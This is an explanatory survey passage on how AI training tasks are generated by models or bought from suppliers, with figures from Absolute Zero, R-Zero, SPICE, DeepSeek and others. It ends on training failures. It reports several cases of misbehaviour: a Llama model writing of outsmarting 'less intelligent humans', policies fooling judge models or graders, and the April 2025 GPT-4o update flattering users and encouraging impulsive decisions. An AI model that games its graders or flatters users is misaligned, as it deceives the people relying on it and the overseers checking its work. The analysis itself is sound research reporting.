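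In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues chose a different rule for rewarding the proposer, the part of the system that invents puzzles. The reward is 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate. A puzzle that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts has a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right in four of eight has a reward of 0.5. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

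### Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero's single model starts each training step as the proposer. Its prompt contains some of its earlier puzzles and an instruction to write a different one. Suppose it writes a program that adds up the digits of a number and chooses 472 as the input. Python runs the program, which returns 13. The system discards the puzzle if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a banned package or gives a different result on a second run. Otherwise, it stores the program, the input and the output.

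The same model then acts as solver. In the first type of puzzle, it is given the program and the input 472, and has to predict the output, 13. In the second, it is given the program and the output 13, and has to find an input that produces it. Python runs the program on the solver's answer, so 94 is also correct because it produces 13 too. In the third, the solver is given a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, and has to write the program. Python tests that program on the hidden half, so a program that only lists the visible answers fails.

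One model both proposes and solves the puzzles. It attempts each puzzle several times, and the share of attempts that succeed determines its reward as proposer. Its reward as solver depends on whether its answer passes a check in Python. Each update then trains the model in both roles. The optimiser calculates a separate baseline for each combination of role and puzzle type, because a good score for inventing a puzzle may be an ordinary score for solving one.

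Python computes the outputs, so the answers stay correct however hard the puzzles become. The check for programs whose output varies is less reliable. A program that returns 0 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise would give the same output on two runs, and so pass, 82 percent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues compared the results with those of models trained on problems that people had collected. The table shows average percentage scores on coding and mathematics tests. For each starting model, the middle row shows the best overall result in their comparison from training on collected problems.

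| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
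| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 28.5 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Curated mathematics problems | 33.7 | 7.2 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Absolute Zero | 31.6 | 6.8 | 19.2 |

The claim that Absolute Zero beats models trained on human data depends on the model it trained from the coding version of Qwen, which had an overall score of 50.4, the highest of any model of its size in the comparison. Training on curated problems did better when the starting model was Llama or the general version of Qwen. The overall score also gives coding and mathematics equal weight. One model that started from the same coding version and trained on 484,000 curated problems scored 45.8 percent in mathematics, well above Absolute Zero's 39.1, but its coding score fell to 37.2.

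Even so, a system given no human-written problems during this training came close to the others or passed them. More surprisingly, practice on programming puzzles raised the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models' mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Some of this gain may have little to do with the puzzles, because Shao and colleagues found that a related Qwen model improved by 21 points with random rewards. But that can't be the whole explanation, because models from the same Qwen2.5 family that were trained on curated coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

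Training the proposer accounted for only a small part of the improvement. The general Qwen model started at 39.8 percent overall. When Zhao and colleagues only prompted it to invent puzzles, and trained it only to solve them, it reached 45.4 percent. Training both roles brought it to 46.8, so more than five of the seven points gained came without any reward for good puzzles. Removing the earlier puzzles from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect than leaving the proposer untrained. It lowered the score by three points, possibly because the new puzzles were then less varied.

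In one of the worrying passages, the Llama version wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment". They concluded that the method still needs oversight and acknowledged that they had not worked out how to manage a self-improving system safely. These passages do not show that inventing its own tasks made the model hostile. Testing that would require training the same Llama model on human-written problems and comparing how often each version wrote such things.

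### R-Zero and its self-made answers

Python can check programs, but many questions have no equivalent checker. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without one in mathematics. They start with two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them, and train the two in turn. The Challenger trains first, for five steps, while the Solver stays fixed. The Solver gives ten answers to each question, and the Challenger earns

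1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

where p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one. This reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. The Challenger loses some of it if the question closely resembles others in the same batch.

The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those for which the Solver's most common answer appears between three and seven times in ten. The Solver trains on these questions for 15 steps, treating its most common answer to each as correct. The next round begins with the improved Solver. Without the repetition penalty, the final mathematics score was 3.3 points lower, and without the filter, the score on more general tests was 4.5 points lower.

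Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics tests rose about seven points from 42.6 percent, but its answer keys became less accurate. To measure this, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. In a second analysis, they used Google's Gemini as the reference. They also tried a version in which one model did both jobs.

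| Round | Correct labels, GPT-4o as reference | Correct labels, Gemini as reference | Mathematics score | Correct labels, one model in both roles | Mathematics score, one model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | not given | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The two references give figures 8 to 14 points apart, so neither should be treated as the true accuracy, but both series fall steeply. The Challenger's reward is highest for questions that split the Solver's answers, and the most common answer to such questions is a poor guide to the right one, which helps explain the decline. The questions also became harder. The first-round Solver correctly answered 59 percent of the first round's questions but only 47 percent of the third round's.

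The mathematics score nevertheless rose until the third round, when more than half the labels were wrong as judged by Gemini, and fell in the fourth. The share of wrong labels does not predict when this decline begins. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71 percent of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49 percent correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that models also decline because training only on their own output may reduce its variety and reinforce their biases. The decline began later in larger models, but it eventually occurred at every size they tested.

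When one model both set the questions and answered them, the score peaked after the first round and the labels were less accurate throughout. Huang and colleagues think a model that sets its own questions becomes overconfident about the answers. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both tasks, but it gets its reference answers by running Python, so overconfidence cannot make them wrong in the same way.

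R-Zero's reward, like other rewards for agreement, could not have revealed the decline. Huang and colleagues noticed it because they kept testing the model on problems with known answers. Yang and colleagues recommend that evaluations of such systems separately measure the policy's abilities, the accuracy of its feedback, and the quality of its tasks. In R-Zero's third round, the policy's abilities were still improving while its feedback was becoming less accurate, so a developer who had measured only the abilities would have had no warning.

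Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with human labels. Averaged across their ten tests, the model scored 45.0 percent with human-labelled data, 44.3 at best with R-Zero's data and 45.7 with a mixture. Running R-Zero first and then training on the human-labelled problems worked best, beating human labels alone by 2.35 points.

Later work reintroduces some human material. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the Challenger is given a few human-written examples when it writes questions, and the Solver trains on questions of medium difficulty from both human and synthetic collections. *MM-Zero* (2026) uses no human data and applies self-training to models that process images. Its solver was still improving after five rounds, when average accuracy reached 56.6 percent. A decline after three or four rounds is therefore not inevitable,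 but five rounds are too few to show whether it would come later.

### Tasks drawn from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failures of closed loops to two causes. Errors in a model's questions and answers accumulate when it trains on them. The model also has trouble writing questions that are new to it, because the part that writes them has the same information as the part that answers them. The SPICE system addresses both problems by letting the question-writer read text that the solver cannot see.

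A single model again plays two roles. As Challenger, it receives a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. As Reasoner, it sees only the question and gives eight answers, which a program compares with the Challenger's answer. The Reasoner earns a reward for matching, while the Challenger earns the most when half the answers match.

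In one example, the passage gives the sizes and distances of the Sun, Moon and Earth. Early in training, the Challenger generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, it used the same passage to generate a question about how far an imaginary planet must be from its star if the planet's moon produces perfect eclipses. To answer, the Reasoner had to work out that the moon and the star must look the same size from the planet.

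Liu and colleagues tested old and new versions of the Challenger and the Reasoner against each other. The share of questions that an early Reasoner could answer fell from 55 to 35 percent when it faced newer Challengers. Newer Reasoners could answer more of an early Challenger's questions, with the share rising from 55 to 85 percent. The Challenger was therefore setting harder questions, and the Reasoner was getting better at answering them.

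Qwen3-4B's average score on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 35.8 to 44.9 percent. It reached 43.0 percent when a much larger fixed model wrote the questions. Liu and colleagues also ran the public code for the earlier systems, which gave 40.7 percent for Absolute Zero and 39.5 percent for R-Zero. Huang and colleagues had instead found R-Zero ahead of Absolute Zero on this model. In both papers the new method scores highest, and differences of about a point between the older methods were not consistent across laboratories and tests.

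In SPICE, the model scored 43.9 percent with the documents and 40.7 percent without them, so access to outside text accounts for about three points of an eight-point gain. Using only mathematical texts produced the best mathematics score, and using only general texts produced the best general reasoning score. People wrote none of the questions, but they influenced what the model learned by choosing the documents.

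Liu and colleagues also compared four ways to reward the Challenger. The table shows the reward each rule gives when one, four, seven or all eight answers match the Challenger's answer, and the average test score of the resulting model. The R-Zero rule instead counts how many answers match the most common one.

| Reward rule | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
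| Absolute Zero (1 − p) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 | 40.7 |
| Threshold (any mixture of success and failure) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 41.4 |
| R-Zero | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 43.6 |
| SPICE | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 44.9 |

The two rules that favour questions with a solve rate near one half did best, as the learnability formula predicts, and the rule that favours the hardest solvable questions did worst. Liu and colleagues compared the rules on one small model, so the exact gaps may differ in other models.

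None of these rules rewards a question for being sound. If a multiple-choice question with four options is so confused that the Reasoner can only guess, it will match the key about twice in eight attempts, and SPICE's formula gives a question with two matches a reward of 0.82. Liu and colleagues argue that taking answers from documents prevents invented facts. This works well for a question such as the Moon's diameter. In the eclipse question, however, the document supplies only the final number. The Challenger supplies the reasoning that connects it to the imaginary planet, and if that reasoning is mistaken, the key will be wrong even though the number came from the document.

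### Generated environments

A model that gives one answer can practise on written questions, but an agent that books travel or manages orders needs working software to practise on. People have built such environments only a few at a time, and τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has three of them.

One shortcut is to have a language model simulate the software by writing each response as the agent acts. This requires a model call at every step, and the simulator can contradict itself, for example by listing an item the agent has already removed from a basket. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write the software once, as ordinary code with a database, and that code then determines what each action does.

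The process begins with the names of 100 popular websites. A language model expands these into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop or a finance service, and writes ten tasks a user might want done in each. The model then designs a database to support those tasks, fills it with sample records, and writes the tools that the agent will use to read and change it. Finally, it writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. Generating 100 environments with GPT-5 cost about $57.

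The system tests validity mainly by running each part separately. If a part fails, the system returns the error message to the language model for another try, up to five times. Between 87 and 88 percent of the databases, sample records and programs worked, and they needed about 1.1 attempts on average. To save money, Wang and colleagues accepted an error rate of up to 10 percent at each stage. If three stages each had a 10 percent error rate and the errors were independent, about 27 percent of environments would contain at least one error.

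Code can also run without errors and still do the wrong thing. For example, a shop can charge the wrong total without producing an error message. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a capable commercial model, completed 62.6 percent of the tasks within 20 steps, which is some evidence that most of them are workable. The completion rate alone doesn't show whether the rest are difficult or broken.

Wang and colleagues expected such faults, so they did not base the reward on the database check alone. A language-model judge reads the agent's actions and the results of the check, and classifies the attempt as completed, partly completed, an error by the agent or an error in the environment. They point out that human-built benchmarks have also needed corrections because rigid checks misjudged some attempts. The judge can prevent an agent from losing reward because a tool crashed. But its classification also determines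 the reward, and Zhou's experiments show that a policy can learn to produce work that a judge wrongly accepts. This judge should be harder to fool than Zhou's because the database record gives it firmer evidence, but it could still be fooled.

The researchers also chose to exclude websites that only display information, actions that depend on clicking through pages, and anything to do with logging in, because a person usually handles that. Agents trained in these environments therefore get no practice with access controls, and nobody can learn from the training how they behave when they encounter them.

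Wang and colleagues trained agents in these environments, with 1,024 copies running at each step, and tested them on three public tool-use benchmarks. They report that the agents generalised strongly, although none of the environments had been designed around the benchmarks. This is important evidence that the agents learned skills that transfer, because an agent that had only learned to exploit faults in the synthetic environments should improve little elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about any single environment, since training can succeed even if some of the 1,000 are faulty.

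*Agent-World* (2026) describes a similarly named system that also adjusts to the agent's weaknesses. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B searches for material from which to build environments, writes the tasks, and writes the code and rubrics for checking them. It also runs diagnostic attempts to find where agents fail. The researchers evaluated the resulting agents on 23 benchmarks, including web search, software engineering and tool use, a much broader test of transfer than three tool-use benchmarks.

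Using one model for so many jobs creates a risk that benchmark scores may not show. If GPT-OSS-120B misunderstands how a tool works, it may write a task that assumes the wrong behaviour and a check that accepts it. The diagnosis could then count an agent as weak for using the tool correctly. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that policies, task generators and evaluators can adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stops improving or gets worse. R-Zero is a measured example in mathematics, where researchers can compare the labels with a stronger model's answers. An equivalent check of a 2,000-line shop with ten tasks would mean reading the code or working through the tasks by hand.

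### What people still supplied

All of these systems reduce the number of tasks that people write, but each depends on choices that people made before training started.

| System | Starting or generating models | Seed material | Source of correct answers | Rules for a valid task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | One trivial program | Python | Runs without errors, gives the same output twice, uses no banned packages |
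| R-Zero | Qwen3, OctoThinker | A prompt asking for competition mathematics | The Solver's most common answer | Correct format; three to seven of ten answers agree |
| SPICE | Qwen3, OctoThinker | 20,000 documents | The Challenger's reading of the document | Correct format that a program can read |
| Agent World Model | GPT-5 to build the environments | 100 website names | Database checks and a language-model judge | Needs stored data, tools rather than clicks, and no login; the code runs |

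The starting models were also pretrained on human writing, and the table leaves out help from stronger models. Before reinforcement learning, Agent-World's agents imitated 40,000 example runs by a version of Doubao, the Chinese company ByteDance's commercial model. Their final scores therefore reflect skills learned from Doubao as well as from the generated environments.

Much of the remaining human work is in writing the prompts. In R-Zero, a human-written prompt instructs the Challenger to act as an expert setter of competition problems, choose from named branches of mathematics, and aim for problems that fewer than 30 percent of advanced high-school students could solve. The Challenger's reward then adjusts the difficulty to the Solver, but it doesn't measure whether mathematics competitions are worth preparing for.

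People wrote these prompts and rules once, but the systems keep producing tasks. R-Zero generates 8,000 candidate questions in every round, and Agent World Model has 10,000 tasks and roughly two million lines of code. To estimate how many of R-Zero's answers were right, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions per round and had GPT-4o answer them.

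## What developers and their suppliers report about human involvement

Absolute Zero and R-Zero include the prompts used and describe many of the failures. Companies that train commercial models tend to describe their methods in more detail than the amount of human work involved. Several Chinese developers, however, have published long technical reports on models that anyone can download. Businesses that sell training tasks, and analysts who follow that market, provide some figures on purchases by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

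### The full recipe for DeepSeek-R1

After pretraining, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without human examples. DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, has a reputation for having done the same, but it went through several further stages, most of which drew on people or earlier human work.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of DeepSeek's paper in the journal *Nature*, reports that DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic for reinforcement learning on reasoning. The mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, and some of the programming tasks came from faults that users had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Every science question was multiple-choice. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness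 is hard to determine, so the difficulty of checking answers limited what the model practised.

These figures do not fit the length of the R1-Zero run. The run used 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or 332,800 in total, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the four sets add up to 80,000. Either the list leaves out part of the training data, or DeepSeek counted questions differently for the two figures. Outsiders can only estimate how many human-written questions the run used, even though DeepSeek documented the run in unusual detail.

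To prepare R1, DeepSeek collected solutions by R1-Zero that had correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model followed their examples to rewrite more of it, and people checked the results. R1's training began with these edited solutions. Because of the editing, R1 often writes "I", whereas R1-Zero was more likely to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek warned that users may trust this style more than they should, because the style reflects the company's engineering and does not show that the model has human-like intelligence.

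After the first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model answer each question several times and kept the correct answers. This produced about 600,000 examples for the model to imitate in a further round of training. When an answer could not be checked by a rule, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, some of which it had already used to train V3.

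A model made the comparisons behind R1's helpfulness reward, as described earlier. For the safety reward, DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. In describing this reward model, DeepSeek does not say whether people or a model assigned the labels. If people did, the labels were probably the largest set of human judgments used to train R1. Otherwise, both of R1's reward models may have been trained without direct human judgments.

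Some human contributions would not appear in any count of labels. The programming sites Codeforces and AtCoder keep their test cases private, so DeepSeek had another of its models write programs that generated tests for 7,655 of their problems. It discarded tests that known correct submissions failed, and favoured tests that exposed faults in incorrect ones. DeepSeek therefore relied on competitors' programs to select the tests, though the competitors had presumably submitted them for reasons unrelated to AI training.

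### Newer technical reports

In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun reports that it uses rules to score logic, code and instruction-following, and a model to check science answers. For requests without a checkable answer, a reward model reasons about the response, compares it with a fixed reference response and estimates the probability that the new response is better. While training this reward model, StepFun used another verifier to reduce its reward for reaching the right preference through faulty reasoning.

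StepFun uses a judge model to mark each criterion for a research report as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun found that "partly satisfied" verdicts often didn't match experts' preferences, so it converted the three verdicts into two. Experts therefore influenced the scoring without grading each report.

In each round, StepFun's policy attempts 256 reasoning questions 16 times each and 512 preference tasks eight times each, or 4,096 attempts of each kind. Preferences therefore seem to play a larger part here than in R1, where DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only near the end. StepFun calls this "human preference feedback", but its main description of the reward model omits how many comparisons were used and whether people made all of them.

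StepFun also built 50,000 programming environments from more than 15,000 GitHub projects, using an automated builder that succeeds about 40 percent of the time. The company trains its model to build environments, and it found that this practice improved the model's programming and that programming practice made it better at building environments.

DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026). It used standard optimisation methods and put most of its effort into producing tasks automatically. It defines a task as a problem, an environment and a system for verifying the result, and trains the model to build tasks that are difficult and correct. DeepSeek calls the model's ability to do this "far from perfect".

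DeepSeek uses agents to build programming tasks. One agent takes a GitHub project or a recorded coding session and checks whether the software can run and whether a program can test it. If so, the agent chooses a starting point and designs the work and the criteria for success. A second agent prepares the files and tests and removes clues to the solution. Several others attempt the task. An inspection agent then checks the environment and the attempts for errors, criteria that do not match the instructions, and ways to cheat. If it finds a fault, a repair agent fixes the task and sends it back for checking. DeepSeek re-examines tasks when it uses them in later runs, because new attempts can reveal new faults.

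Much of the raw material still comes from people. DeepSeek encourages employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their normal work and to share records of their sessions if they wish. Its pipeline then imitates the tools they used and recreates situations in which the model failed. An employee's complaint can therefore lead to a whole training environment, whereas a rater who chooses between two answers adds a single comparison. But the employee may never see that environment, and DeepSeek does not mention people reading the finished tasks in its description of the process.

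Zhou found that different judges accept many of the same wrong answers, and using a model as inspector raises the same problem. DeepSeek's inspector gets better evidence from several agents' attempts at a task than it would from a plausible task description, but the attempts are less useful when all the agents misunderstand the task in the same way.

DeepSeek attributes "essentially all" of its post-training gains to better synthetic tasks and environments. Its charts show scores rising as reinforcement learning on these tasks continues, which is good evidence that generated tasks can work at commercial scale. The charts are weak evidence that generated tasks work better than human-made ones, because they don't compare the two.

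The table compares what the developers state about four models.

| Model | What supplies the scores | Who or what sets the tasks | Quantities given | Not stated in the main account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rules that apply stored answers and tests | Mostly existing human-written questions, with some generated puzzles | 80,000 reasoning questions listed | How this list fits a run that implies about 208,000 |
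| DeepSeek-R1 | The same rules, plus reward models | The same sources, plus public datasets and users' requests | 66,000 helpfulness comparisons; 106,000 safety prompts; about 800,000 examples for imitation | Who or what labelled the safety responses |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Rules, verifier models, a reward model and a judge with rubrics | Public datasets, user sessions, GitHub projects and generated tasks | 870,687 examples for the first stage of imitation; 50,000 programming environments | The number of preference comparisons and how many people made |
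| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Verification systems built with each task | Models, working from people's sessions and GitHub projects | Millions of isolated environments running at once | The number of different tasks and how many people read |

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, combined automatic checks with the model's own criticism of its outputs in *Kimi K2* (2025). It also generated tools, agents and tasks, and trained the model in real and synthetic environments. Kimi (2026) presents the later K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3's training used 51 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which agents practise. That figure measures computing activity rather than the supply of tasks, since a developer could start 50 million sandboxes by running 50,000 environments 1,000 times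 each, whether people or models had built the environments.

Developers can also describe a method in detail but leave out basic facts about its data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a project that rates developers' openness, gave DeepSeek a score of zero on disclosure of its largest public data sources.

### The market for environments

Barber and Denain studied the suppliers in a January 2026 report published by Epoch AI, a research organisation. They heard from 18 people at environment start-ups, leading AI laboratories and newer ones, half by call and half in writing. Specialised start-ups now compete with older data-labelling firms such as Surge and Mercor, and the laboratories also build environments themselves. Software companies sometimes help build environments around their own products, whose unusual cases they know best.

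A typical product is a working copy of a website or office program, with tasks and a grader. An agent might have to find the cheapest suitable flat on a copy of Airbnb, or turn raw sales figures into a table in a copy of Excel. One copy of an office program may support hundreds of tasks, while programming environments often contain only one task. The interviewees expected office work to be a major source of growth.

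The prices they reported vary with the quality of the work and with whether a buyer wants exclusive use.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

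The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report does not establish what Anthropic spent. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it went on the surrounding software. Even that sum would be small beside the cost of computing, since Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

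Buyers care most about whether the grader is hard to fool. In a programming task, for instance, an agent may look up the answer or find a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Suppliers often need many rounds of testing and repair to close such loopholes. One researcher complained that many copied websites are too buggy to use for training.

Tasks also need to be checked for difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 percent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. The training algorithm GRPO needs at least one success in a group of attempts. If the model succeeds 2 percent of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 28 percent chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 73 percent chance. A task that the model never solves may still be sound, and one way to check is to have another person solve it without seeing the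 answer.

The interviewees had more trouble managing experts than finding them. One researcher asked how a company could be sure that its contractors were "not just using LLMs". A buyer may therefore pay for human work and receive tasks that a language model wrote. A laboratory's spending on contractors puts only an upper limit on the human work it gets, and the actual amount may be much lower.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google buy

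Kourabi and Patel (2026) give some detail on individual buyers in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, though they present many of their findings as beliefs or estimates. They think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new supplier's first customer. Encouraging many suppliers may keep prices down, but coordinating them takes effort, and they believe Anthropic makes most suppliers follow its technical standards.

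They believe OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. It has bought hundreds of website copies and is building its own team to manage human data. At $20,000 each, 500 such copies would cost $10 million. Google's buying is less centralised, and the company has less need for imitations because it owns programs such as Docs and Sheets.

In this market, software engineers build the environment, and specialists such as doctors, lawyers or accountants often define what counts as good work. The specialists may design the tasks, write example solutions, set the scoring criteria and sometimes grade the results. According to Kourabi and Patel, people write most of the grading rubrics, although some companies are trying to get models to write them. Developers can use one rubric to score thousands of attempts, so a small amount of expert work can shape a long training run.

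These accounts do not show how much human input went into any particular model. A laboratory can use a purchased environment for reinforcement learning, for testing, or to collect successful attempts for a model to imitate. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to know how customers divide their use among these purposes. Suppliers may understand a task's weaknesses but never see how the model being trained behaves in it, while the laboratory's researchers can see that behavior but may not know about the weaknesses.

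System cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's abilities and safety, would have to give quantities to show how much training depended on people. A statement that a company used human feedback, AI feedback and reinforcement learning in environments would be equally true whether people judged a thousand responses or a million, and whether experts wrote every task or only the first few examples. Evaluation scores would not show this either, because very different mixtures of these methods can produce similar scores.

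### A few expensive tasks or many cheap ones

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the economic case for careful human work. Its three writers are at Mechanize, which sells training environments and would profit if laboratories took this advice.

They started from the cost of using a task. Suppose each attempt produces 500,000 tokens and computing time is worth $15 per million tokens, the price customers then paid for output from the model Grok 4. One attempt costs $7.50, and 64 attempts cost $480. Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on making the task would then be a false economy if the result taught the model less. They predicted that within about a year laboratories would spend a few thousand dollars per task and turn away from cheap generated ones.

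The exact sum depends on uncertain assumptions. Erdil and colleagues attribute the group of 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16 attempts per question, which would lower the cost to $120 per run and $600 over five runs. The figure of 500,000 tokens was also a projection, five times the length they were seeing at the time. However, Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned groups of 64 and 128 for hard tasks, and attempts by agents can be very long.

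Their general point still holds after these changes. Agent World Model's 100 environments, with ten tasks each, cost about $57 to generate, or roughly 6 cents per task. If training on each task costs $600, a bad generated task wastes almost as much money as a bad handmade one that cost $100 to make.

This argument supports making tasks better, but human work isn't the only way to do that. At the same token price, $2,000 would pay for about 270 trial attempts by agents, which might reveal many faults before training starts. DeepSeek's newer pipeline similarly has several agents attempt each programming task. Which approach is better depends on whether the faults show up when agents try the task, or only someone who knows the job would notice that the task requires the wrong thing.

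Besides handmade and generated tasks, developers can draw on a large supply of human work that nobody originally intended for training. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks that starts from 450,000 proposed changes to GitHub projects. An automatic process sets up each project and runs its tests before and after the change. It accepts a task only if the change makes at least one failing test pass and breaks none that passed before. Filtering leaves 21,336 tasks, less than 5 percent of the original number. People wrote the descriptions, solutions and tests while trying to repair their own software.

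According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. They also describe how a language model can extend such collections by inserting bugs into working code and keeping those that break an existing test.

The evidence so far does not settle Mechanize's prediction. In January 2026, most reported prices were still between $200 and $2,000 a task. By September, DeepSeek was crediting its gains to large-scale automated production, which is evidence against the prediction. But DeepSeek is only one company, and it began with difficult work from employees and partners. That work may have provided some of the quality that Erdil and colleagues expect a laboratory to buy from experts.

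### Why companies buy what research systems can generate

Research on tasks that models create for themselves has concentrated on problems whose correct answers are easy to obtain. Absolute Zero, for example, gets them by running Python code. But if a company wants an agent to prepare slides from a client's instructions, someone has to decide what the client would accept. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees made a similar point about code, where many solutions may pass the tests but some reflect better engineering decisions. Such work needs more human judgment, even when a model can produce any number of plausible exercises.

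Researchers and companies also judge success differently. R-Zero succeeded as research because it improved a model without human-written problems. Human-labelled problems brought a further gain, and a company competing for customers has good reason to pay for it.

The difference may partly reflect timing. Barber and Denain gathered their evidence before DeepSeek described its September pipeline, and DeepSeek's wording suggests that models have only recently become able to build useful tasks. The difference may also reflect who gave the evidence, since people who sell environments know about the tasks laboratories buy but see little of what laboratories generate in private.

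Technical reports can make training look less dependent on human work than it is, because a developer may describe an automated method without listing its purchases. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and to Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and that access to purchased environments contributed heavily to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they give no count of tasks. If they are right, human-made tasks matter even at companies whose published work emphasises synthetic data.

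### Training without human data at Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver, co-author of *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, has founded a laboratory in London. The investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it intends to build a "superlearner" with no pretraining and no human data. The system would learn everything, from basic movement to language and science, through the results of its actions. It would depend far less on people than Absolute Zero, which started from a pretrained model.

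Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, which co-led Ineffable Intelligence's first round of funding. They report no results from the company. They base their case on Silver's earlier work at DeepMind, especially AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. They put its rating at more than 5,000 Elo points, compared with about 3,700 for an earlier version trained partly on human games. Under the Elo formula, a player 1,300 points ahead should win more than 99.9 percent of games. AlphaGo Zero also used a different neural network, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of removing human games.

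That system had an exact simulator of Go, and each game had an indisputable winner. A general learner would need a world rich enough to teach it science and a way to tell success from failure there, and Huang and Lin do not explain how the company will provide either. They refer to "a world built to teach it", which people will have to build unless another system does. If the approach works, Byrnes's concern would apply especially strongly, because the learner would not have the habits that language models pick up from human writing.

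## Failures in real training runs and deployed systems

AI companies publish much less about training failures than about their training methods. The most detailed accounts come from OpenAI, partly because some of its failures affected the public or other companies.

A failure can begin with a score that rewards something the developers did not want, a task that nobody can complete properly, or an environment that allows more than its builders intended. The people monitoring the run can also miss a warning, or see it and let the run continue. Most of the cases below involve more than one of these problems.

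### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

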